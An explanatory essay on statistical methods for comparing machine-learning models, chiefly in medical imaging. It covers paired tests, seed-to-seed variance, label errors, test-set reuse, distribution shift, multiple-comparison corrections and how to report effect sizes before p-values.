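In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by averaging. They trained a network to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete measurements and compared it with an older one on scans of 50 people, with 8,000 slices from one type of scan alone. They calculated PSNR and SSIM for each slice, averaged them over each person's scan, and ran paired t-tests on the averages. This gives the right standard error without an estimate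 of $\rho$, because the variation among the averages already reflects correlation within a scan. It also weights every person equally, whereas a test on slices gives more weight to people with more slices.

Two radiologists also rated the scans, which gave 100 paired ratings from 50 people. Shang and colleagues used a clustered Wilcoxon test, which allows for correlation between the ratings of the same person's scan. One way to build such a test is to reverse the signs of both radiologists' differences for each person together, instead of separately, when working out which rank sums chance could produce. The radiologists agreed closely, so the second added little independent information. If their differences had a correlation of 0.9, the 100 ratings would be worth about 53 independent ones. The new network's lead was still large enough to give p < 0.0001 in every comparison. On the most complete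 measurements, it received the top rating at least 95% of the time, while the older network never scored above 3 out of 5.

These methods require a record of which images belong together. Bamwenda and colleagues could not group their white blood cell images by patient because the identifiers were missing.

### Retraining the networks

*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) gives no p-values for networks trained only once, on the grounds that such p-values would describe variation across images but not across training runs.

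Three recent studies show how large the variation between training runs can be compared with the gap between methods:

- Gamazo Tejero, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *SAM-DA*, compared ways of adapting a general segmentation model to medical images. They trained each version four times and scored it by IoU, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together.
- *Medical Image Segmentation based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss* (2026) compared two loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. After comparing single runs, the researchers retrained each network with five seeds.
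- *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of an image classifier on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects, with three seeds each.

| Comparison | Gap between methods | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two adapted models, retinal scans (IoU) | 0.4 points | 0.6 and 1.2 points |
| Two loss functions, spleen scans (Dice) | 0.5 to 2 points | 0.8 and 2.3 points |
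| Two classifiers, ImageNet-R (accuracy) | 0.1 points | 0.4 and 0.1 points |

The new loss function had the higher mean Dice in four of five seeds on the spleen scans, but according to the paper, five seeds are too few to confirm individual gaps of this size. If the runs are independent, detecting a one-point gap with 80% probability would take about 47 runs of each method. On ImageNet-R, the gap is 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 0.8.

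Comparing a single run of each method can rank them in the wrong order. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) trained two types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using 15 seeds for each. The convolutional network was better on average, with accuracies from 64.8% to 67.0%, compared with 63.8% to 65.1% for the vision transformer. But a researcher who got the worst convolutional run and the best transformer run would have concluded the opposite. The convolutional network's accuracy varied more on the harder CIFAR-100, from 17.9% to 28.5%.

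Language models vary in the same way. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with different seeds, which changed only the starting values of some added weights and the order of the training data. The paper reports a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points for a benchmark of 1,000 items, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

Suppose researchers train each method $R$ times, and the true mean score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the difference between the *methods* is then roughly

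$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{R}}.$$

More images reduce only the first term. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.005 in the running example, where $s$ is 0.02, and each network is trained once. The standard error is 0.0073 with 100 images and 0.0071 with 10,000. The observed difference on 10,000 images was 0.001, with a 95% interval of 0.0006 to 0.0014 for the two trained networks, but the interval for the methods would be about −0.013 to 0.015. With 10,000 images, each method would need about 570 training runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.001 between the methods.

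Some of the variation between seeds may come from the choice of test images, and a larger test set would reduce that part. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reviews two earlier results. Picard (2021) trained the same network on ImageNet photographs with 50 seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1% in accuracy and a gap of 0.5% between the best and worst. Jordan (2023) found that seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better, on average, on a second set, with a correlation of 3.1%. Jordan's networks therefore seem to have had nearly equal true accuracy, with much of the apparent difference between seeds coming from the particular test data.

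The paper's own experiments show much larger and more lasting differences in certified robustness, the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no small change to the image can alter the network's answer. Over 10 seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83%. The correlations between test sets were 96.3% and 45.5%, so a seed that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. Researchers therefore can't assume that retraining affects one task as it does another. In *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark of satellite images, the standard deviation of the same accuracy measure across three seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.029, depending on the fine-tuned model.

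Gao and colleagues cite the agreement between Camyla's two runs as evidence of stability. On the 16 datasets where both runs succeeded, their best Dice scores had a correlation of 0.978. But the datasets vary widely in difficulty, with the best existing networks scoring from 23% to 94%, so almost any two sets of reasonable networks would correlate strongly. The two runs' scores on these 16 datasets differed by 1.56 percentage points on average, which is more than one run's average gain of 1.18 points across all 31 datasets.

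### Errors in labels and scoring

Random mistakes in the labels mostly add noise, which a larger test set averages out, but mistakes that follow a pattern can favour one model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 6% of the 50,000 labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, which is about 3,000 labels. Suppose model A reproduces 1,000 of these wrong labels and model B reproduces 750, perhaps because A has learned the same mistakes from the training data. A then gains 250 answers on B, or half a percentage point of accuracy, by repeating more of the labels' mistakes. If researchers added images labelled by the same process, A's undeserved lead would remain at half a point and its p-value would shrink.

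A reference image can be wrong too. For the 50 people in Shang and colleagues' comparison, the scanner had skipped some measurements to save time, so the researchers filled the gaps with an older reconstruction method and used the results as the fully sampled references. Any error from that method became part of the target for both networks. Such errors are unlikely to explain a lead as large as the one they found, but they could matter if the networks differed by only a few thousandths in SSIM.

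Scoring rules can affect a result more than the choice of model does. Mostafa and colleagues report a mean Dice of 0.9132 on slices with a tumour but only 0.6859 on all 442 test slices. The lower mean counts each of the 110 healthy slices as zero, even if the network correctly leaves it blank. If each correct blank scored 1 instead, the mean could be as high as 0.93. When two papers use different rules, the gap between their scores is little evidence of a difference between their networks, however many slices they test. Mostafa and colleagues also decline to claim that their network beats nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system, because they took its score of 0.8450 from the validation data and calculated it by a different procedure.

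Recalculating the same scores can change them slightly. In *Medical Image Segmentation*, the researchers recomputed the Dice scores of their saved networks and compared them with the reported values in 130 checks. The largest discrepancy was 0.0007, part of which may be rounding. That is almost as large as the 0.0008 gap between SegResNet and Hossain and Khan's decoder.

### Repeated use of one test set

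A p-value is valid only if the researcher didn't choose the model because of its score on the test images. Suppose a researcher tries 28 new networks, all exactly as good as an existing one, and reports the best. If the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one new network scored significantly higher than the existing one. The chance is lower in practice because the comparisons all use the same images and the same existing network.

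A larger test set reduces how much selecting the best network inflates its score, but it doesn't correct the p-value. The best of 28 equally good networks will score about two standard errors too high. In the running example, that is 0.004 with 100 images and 0.0004 with 10,000. The false positive rate is the same for both, because the score difference needed for significance shrinks along with the error.

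One Camyla run tried an average of 28 networks per dataset and appears to have used the same images to guide the search and to test the result. On a set of eye photographs, the system compared each attempt's Dice score with the existing network's 0.7142 and used the outcome to plan further attempts. The best attempt scored 0.8191, and both scores reappear in the final significance test on eight images. The existing network was also the best of several on the same images, so its score may be too high as well, which would offset some of the new network's advantage.

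By contrast, *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* kept the test images out of the search. A language-model agent programmed and tuned 26 methods for turning X-ray measurements into images. The agent saw results only on separate validation images, and the researchers scored the test set once, after the search ended.

### A change of conditions

Test images from one type of scanner can't show how a model will perform on another. On 480 retinal images from the type of scanner used in training, Gamazo Tejero and colleagues' method had a mean IoU of 75.4, slightly below the 76.0 from retraining the whole segmentation model. On 1,252 images from another type of scanner, their method scored higher, 70.2 to 65.4. The standard deviation between runs also rose, from 0.6 to 3.1 for their method and from 0.6 to 5.1 for full retraining, even though the second test set was larger. With four runs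 of each, the reversal is uncertain.

The CT study tested a change of conditions on many more methods. It measured each method's headroom, the share of the error in a standard reconstruction that the method removes:

$$\text{headroom} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE of the method}}{\text{RMSE of the standard reconstruction}}\right),$$

where RMSE is the typical pixel error. A score of 1 means a perfect image, and 0 means no improvement.

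The researchers used two test sets, whose sizes strongly affected the p-values. One contained low-dose scans from five patients. The three best methods had headrooms of 0.376, 0.374 and 0.370, and a paired t-test found no significant difference between them. A much smaller network scored 0.324, with p-values of 0.02 to 0.027 against those three. The researchers say it ties with them at the 1% level, but the evidence for a tie is weak because a test on five patients has little power at such a strict level.

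The other test set contained 200 computer-generated breast images, enough for even tiny mean differences to reach p < 0.01. The researchers therefore reported $d_z$ and the raw difference, and concluded that p-values from the two test sets are not comparable. Although $d_z$ depends less on sample size than a p-value does, both apply only to the conditions tested, in this case breast images without noise.

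The researchers tested whether the ranking would hold for realistic measurements by adding mild noise, about 1–2% for the X-rays that passed through the most tissue. They scored the same trained networks on the same 200 images, then retrained the networks on noisy data and scored them again. The table shows the headroom of four methods.

| Method | No noise | Noise, without retraining | Noise, after retraining |
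|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised dual-domain network | 0.895 | 0.000 | 0.958 |
| ITNet | 0.893 | 0.578 | 0.938 |
| Learned primal-dual | 0.723 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Bilateral filter (no retraining) | 0.276 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

Without retraining, the best method on clean data became useless on noisy data, and none of the five leaders stayed in the top five. The rank correlation between the clean and noisy results was 0.04, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The two rankings were therefore almost unrelated, although the study describes the ranking as nearly inverted.

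The study attributes the collapse to the dual-domain network having learned to clean up noise-free reconstructions without a model of the scanner. The learned primal-dual method, by contrast, checks its image against the X-ray measurements as it works, and the bilateral filter applies a simple smoothing rule. Headroom compares each method with a standard reconstruction from the same data, and noise makes that reconstruction worse, so headroom scores with and without noise are not directly comparable. The dual-domain network's quality did still fall, since its SSIM on the noisy data was only 0.35, compared with 0.99 for learned primal-dual.

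Retraining raised the rank correlation to 0.61 and returned the dual-domain network to first place. A hospital might choose that network if it could retrain it on its own noisy data, but should avoid it if it had to use it as supplied. The researchers didn't search for new settings when they retrained, so further tuning might have improved some methods. They also tried only one level of noise, and warn that real scans can differ in many other ways, including anatomy and disease.

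The 200 images make each method's score precise, but the sample size for the rank correlation is the number of methods. About 20 methods scored above zero on the clean data, and several were variants of one design. Even if all 20 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.4 to 0.5 without retraining and from about 0.2 to 0.8 after retraining. Testing on more breast images would hardly narrow either interval.

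## How to report a comparison

Many papers that compare models don't report whether chance could explain the difference. *Statistical Inference* (Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, 2021) examined 111 papers from RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, that proposed a new or improved algorithm and compared it with others. It found no significance test in 65 (59%). Another 12 claimed significance without naming the test, 26 named the test, and 8 gave confidence intervals or standard errors instead.

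Significance tests are more common in research on search engines. Urbano cites surveys of papers from two search conferences, SIGIR and ECIR, which found that about 65% used the t-test and 25% used the Wilcoxon test. These are probably percentages of the papers that ran a test, because an earlier survey by Sakai found that nearly 30% of search papers reported no test.

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones, but few supported the claim with a significance test.

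| Field | Papers with a significance test | Typical test set |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2006–2015 | 70–72% | 50 queries |
| Recommender systems, 2019–2020 | 34% | More than 1,000 users |
| Medical image classification, 2023 | 13% | 500 images |
| Medical image segmentation, 2023 | 10% | 62 images |

With 62 images, a small lead could often be due to chance. Christodoulou and colleagues used the published scores and typical correlations between models to estimate the probability that the best method in each paper was really no better than the runner-up. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. The median lead in Dice was 0.01, and they calculate that confirming a lead of that size requires a test set about ten times the median size.

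A larger test set would show whether the lead of 0.01 is real, but not whether it matters. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the segmentation papers, therefore suggests borrowing the "superiority margins" that clinical trials use. Only one of the 221 segmentation papers reported a confidence interval, and more than half gave no measure of variability.

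### A p-value that hides the direction

Ali, Oyelere and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation*, describe HybridMS, a network that outlines lungs on chest X-rays. They made it by retraining an existing network, MedSAM, on outlines that clinicians had corrected. A Wilcoxon test on the Dice scores before and after retraining gave p < 0.001, which they describe as "confirming that the improvements after retraining were statistically significant". But the table containing this p-value gives the mean change in Dice, after minus before, as −0.0007 (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to −0.0005), so according to the table, retraining made the outlines very slightly worse.

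Another table in the paper shows Dice rising from 0.9435 to 0.9538. The two tables also differ on precision (the share of the model's outlined area that is correct) and recall (the share of the true area that the outline covers).

| Measure | Change between the reported averages | Mean change in the table of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | +0.0103 | −0.0007 |
| Precision | −0.0064 | +0.0022 |
| Recall | +0.0256 | −0.0034 |

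If both tables described the same networks and images, the two columns would match. Subtracting the scores in the wrong order could explain the opposite signs, but not why one change in Dice is about fifteen times as large as the other. It is therefore unclear whether retraining helped. The p-value doesn't resolve this, because a two-sided test doesn't distinguish a gain from a loss.

The test set had only 107 images, so this kind of mistake can happen without a huge sample. The interval implies that the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.001, which is small enough to make a change of 0.0007 highly statistically significant.

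### An order for the results

A paper can make such mistakes easier to notice by presenting the size and direction of the difference before the p-value. The following order does this:

1. *The question and the independent unit.* Readers need to know whether the claim is about two trained networks or two training methods, and how many independent observations support it. Krishnamachari gives the example of a simulation that tracks a million data packets in one run, which provides one independent observation of the system, not a million.
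2. *The margin and its source.* Stating the margin before the results, with the date or document that fixed it, lets readers check that the results didn't influence it. Krishnamachari considers a margin based on a service requirement or a known level of noise more defensible than a round number.
3. *The mean paired difference and its 95% confidence interval, in the metric's own units.* This shows the direction, size and precision of the result, and readers can compare it with a margin of their own. Separate intervals for the two models are a poor substitute because they ignore the pairing.
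4. *The shares of cases that improved and worsened.* A mean gain of 0.01 could come from a small improvement on every image or a large one on a few.
5. *Severe failures of each model.* A few disastrous outlines barely change the mean but may decide whether a model is safe to use. Krishnamachari advises against quietly dropping crashed runs for a similar reason, since the crash rate is itself a result.
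6. *The verdict against the margin.* The models may be equivalent, one may be better by more than the margin, or the data may be insufficient to decide.
7. *The p-value, with the name of the test and the number of comparisons.* It comes last because it concerns only the null hypothesis, and readers who see it first may mistake it for the size of the effect. They need the test's name because a t-test and a Wilcoxon test can disagree.

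Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report much of this in *Training-only ultrasound-specific augmentation for ovarian tumor segmentation*. They trained a network to outline ovarian tumours on ordinary ultrasound images, then tested it on 170 images taken with a contrast agent, which look quite different. They wanted to know whether blurring the training images, varying their brightness and adding noise would help the network outline tumours on the contrast images.

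Mean Dice on the contrast images rose by 0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0167). The score improved on 62.9% of the images and worsened on 37.1%. The share with a Dice below 0.5 fell from 55.9% to 51.8%, a net change of seven images, while the share below 0.2 stayed at 8.2%. The Wilcoxon test gave p < 0.001.

The other figures show that the network still fails on half the images and that the mean gain might be zero, but a reader who saw only the p-value might expect a dependable improvement. The interval implies a $t$ of about 1.9, so a paired t-test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. Wang and colleagues explain that the interval describes the mean while the Wilcoxon test describes the distribution of differences. However, they also say the gain is modest because the interval includes zero. Including zero shows that the gain is uncertain, while the upper end, 0.0167, limits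 how large it could be.

The researchers didn't specify a margin, so no verdict is possible. With a margin of 0.01, the result would be undecided, because the 90% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.015. The researchers also had no patient identifiers, so they couldn't check how many independent patients the 170 images represent.

Wang and colleagues did check whether the gain would persist after retraining. Over five rounds of training on different parts of the data, the gain averaged 0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.013, and three of the five rounds showed a clear improvement. The same treatment of the training images raised mean Dice by 0.030 and 0.048 in two other networks. These results are stronger evidence for the training method than the p-value is, although they trained each of the other networks only once per setting.

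### Correcting for several comparisons

If a researcher runs $m$ independent tests at level $\alpha$ and every null hypothesis is true, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, or equivalently multiplies each p-value by that number. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, and Williams notes that it works even if the tests are not independent.

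The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times $\alpha/m$, and counts it and all those before it as significant. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Krishnamachari recommends this when a paper runs many tests and reports which ones succeeded.

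Wang and colleagues ran 20 tests on the contrast images, comparing four ways of altering the training images on five metrics. Sixteen p-values were below 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and two of the sixteen are above it: those for the gain in Dice from blurring alone (p = 0.003) and the gain in boundary accuracy from the combined treatment (p = 0.005). All sixteen results remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Bonferroni is probably too strict here, because some of the metrics measure nearly the same thing.

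Neither correction covers tests that a researcher could have run but didn't report. Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths. If the data influence which metric or subset a paper emphasises, the effective number of comparisons is larger than the number in the table. Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting every configuration, including unfavourable ones.

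Williams follows a 2012 paper by Gelman and colleagues, who worry less about false positives because they rarely believe that a difference is exactly zero. A region of practical equivalence also already discounts trivial differences. But the best of many models still tends to have an inflated score, and the flat prior in Williams's examples doesn't reduce the inflation. A statistical model that treats all the algorithms' effects as draws from one distribution would pull extreme estimates towards the average. Williams mentions this option but leaves it for future work.

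On a large test set, correcting the p-value usually changes little. For the two segmentation networks with a Dice difference of 0.001, the p-value on 10,000 images was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying it by 20 gives about 10⁻⁵, still far below 0.05. The correction makes false positives less likely, but it doesn't screen out real differences that are too small to matter.

### One comparison reported twice

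Suppose a hospital tests those two networks on 10,000 scans. A paper could report the result in one sentence:

> Network A significantly outperformed network B (p < 0.001).

Or it could follow the order above:

> The hospital wants to know whether to replace trained network B with trained network A. The test set contains one scan from each of 10,000 patients. Before the test, the hospital set a margin of 0.005 for mean Dice, because a pilot on other scans showed that a gain of this size would save just enough correction time to cover A's higher running costs. It also set a margin of 30 failures (scans with a Dice below 0.5) per 10,000, the number of extra outlines that staff could redraw without delaying treatment. Mean Dice was 0.901 for A and 0.900 for B, a paired difference of 0.001 (95% confidence interval 0.0006 to 0.0014). A was better on 52% of scans, worse on 47% and equal on 1%.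 A failed on 130 scans and B on 118, a difference of 12 (95% interval −2 to 26). The 90% intervals for both differences lie inside their margins, so the networks are equivalent for this purpose. A paired t-test on the Dice scores gave p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ after a Bonferroni correction for comparing A with three other networks.

The one-sentence version might persuade the hospital to buy A. The longer version shows that A's gain wouldn't cover its costs and that A may fail slightly more often. It also lets another hospital reach a different conclusion. If A cost almost nothing extra to run there, a margin of 0.0005 might be reasonable, and the whole 95% interval for the Dice difference lies above that margin.

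### What current guidance recommends

Williams ends his 2026 review with a six-item checklist. He advises researchers to clarify their question, choose a loss that suits the application, identify the sources of variation, run an appropriate test and check its assumptions, and report what they infer from the result. The last item is to think, because tests are easy to apply blindly.

Krishnamachari's ten-item list for computing papers gives more detail on what to print. It includes effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals, paired comparisons, several training seeds or trials, and an account of where the method does not help. For the main result, he recommends giving the absolute difference first, then the relative difference, the interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and finally the test. Both texts discuss a margin, but neither list includes one, so an author who reads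 only the lists could omit it.

In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, Lones (2021) advises researchers to set aside test data at the start, choose between models on separate validation data, and use the test set only once, on a single final model. He also advises correcting for multiple comparisons when comparing several models.

The guides disagree about which test to use. Krishnamachari recommends rank tests such as the Wilcoxon as the default for computing data, while Urbano wants search researchers to replace the Wilcoxon test with the t-test. They conflict less over large sets of test images, because Krishnamachari warns that the Wilcoxon test assumes roughly symmetric differences and recommends a paired bootstrap for machine-learning metrics. The bootstrap draws $N$ paired differences at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After thousands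 of repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the confidence interval. The bootstrap and the t-test both address the mean difference, and on a large test set they give nearly the same interval.

Medical imaging has no agreed standard for reporting uncertainty yet. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compares confidence interval methods on 24 segmentation and classification tasks and describes its results as groundwork for future consensus guidelines. A checklist may not be enough to change practice, since more than half of the 2023 segmentation papers gave no measure of variation even though MICCAI's checklist already asked for one. Williams also points out that the checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS mainly asks for error bars on each algorithm, which do not account for pairing.

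### Whether to keep the p-value

Ihemelandu and Ekstrand's 2021 paper summarises a disagreement among statisticians about the significance threshold. A group of 72 researchers proposed lowering the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. McShane and colleagues consider that insufficient and would abandon significance testing, keeping the p-value as one piece of evidence among many.

A stricter threshold does little to keep trivial differences from reaching significance on large test sets. In the running example, an observed difference of 0.001 reaches p = 0.05 at about 1,540 images and p = 0.005 at about 3,150. A researcher who roughly doubles the test set can meet the stricter threshold with the same one-voxel difference.

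Williams would replace p-values with Bayesian estimates, partly because researchers often misread p-values. Ben Carterette, a search researcher, also favours a move to Bayesian models in the long term. He argues that a p-value can't have an objective meaning, but defends the t-test as useful for many of its current purposes. For large test sets, Ihemelandu and Ekstrand would keep the p-value alongside the effect size.

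If a paper reports the mean paired difference with its confidence interval, the p-value from a t-test adds little and can be left out, because a reader can calculate it from the interval. However, many medical imaging papers report neither an interval nor a test, so readers cannot judge whether an apparent improvement is due to chance. Removing p-values from the other papers without requiring intervals would make this problem more common.

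A p-value can also help readers find errors. In Desai and colleagues' study of multiple sclerosis lesions, readers could tell from the p-value of 0.18 that the published effect size of 0.82 was wrong. They could check this only because the paper named the test and gave the exact p-value and the number of non-zero differences.
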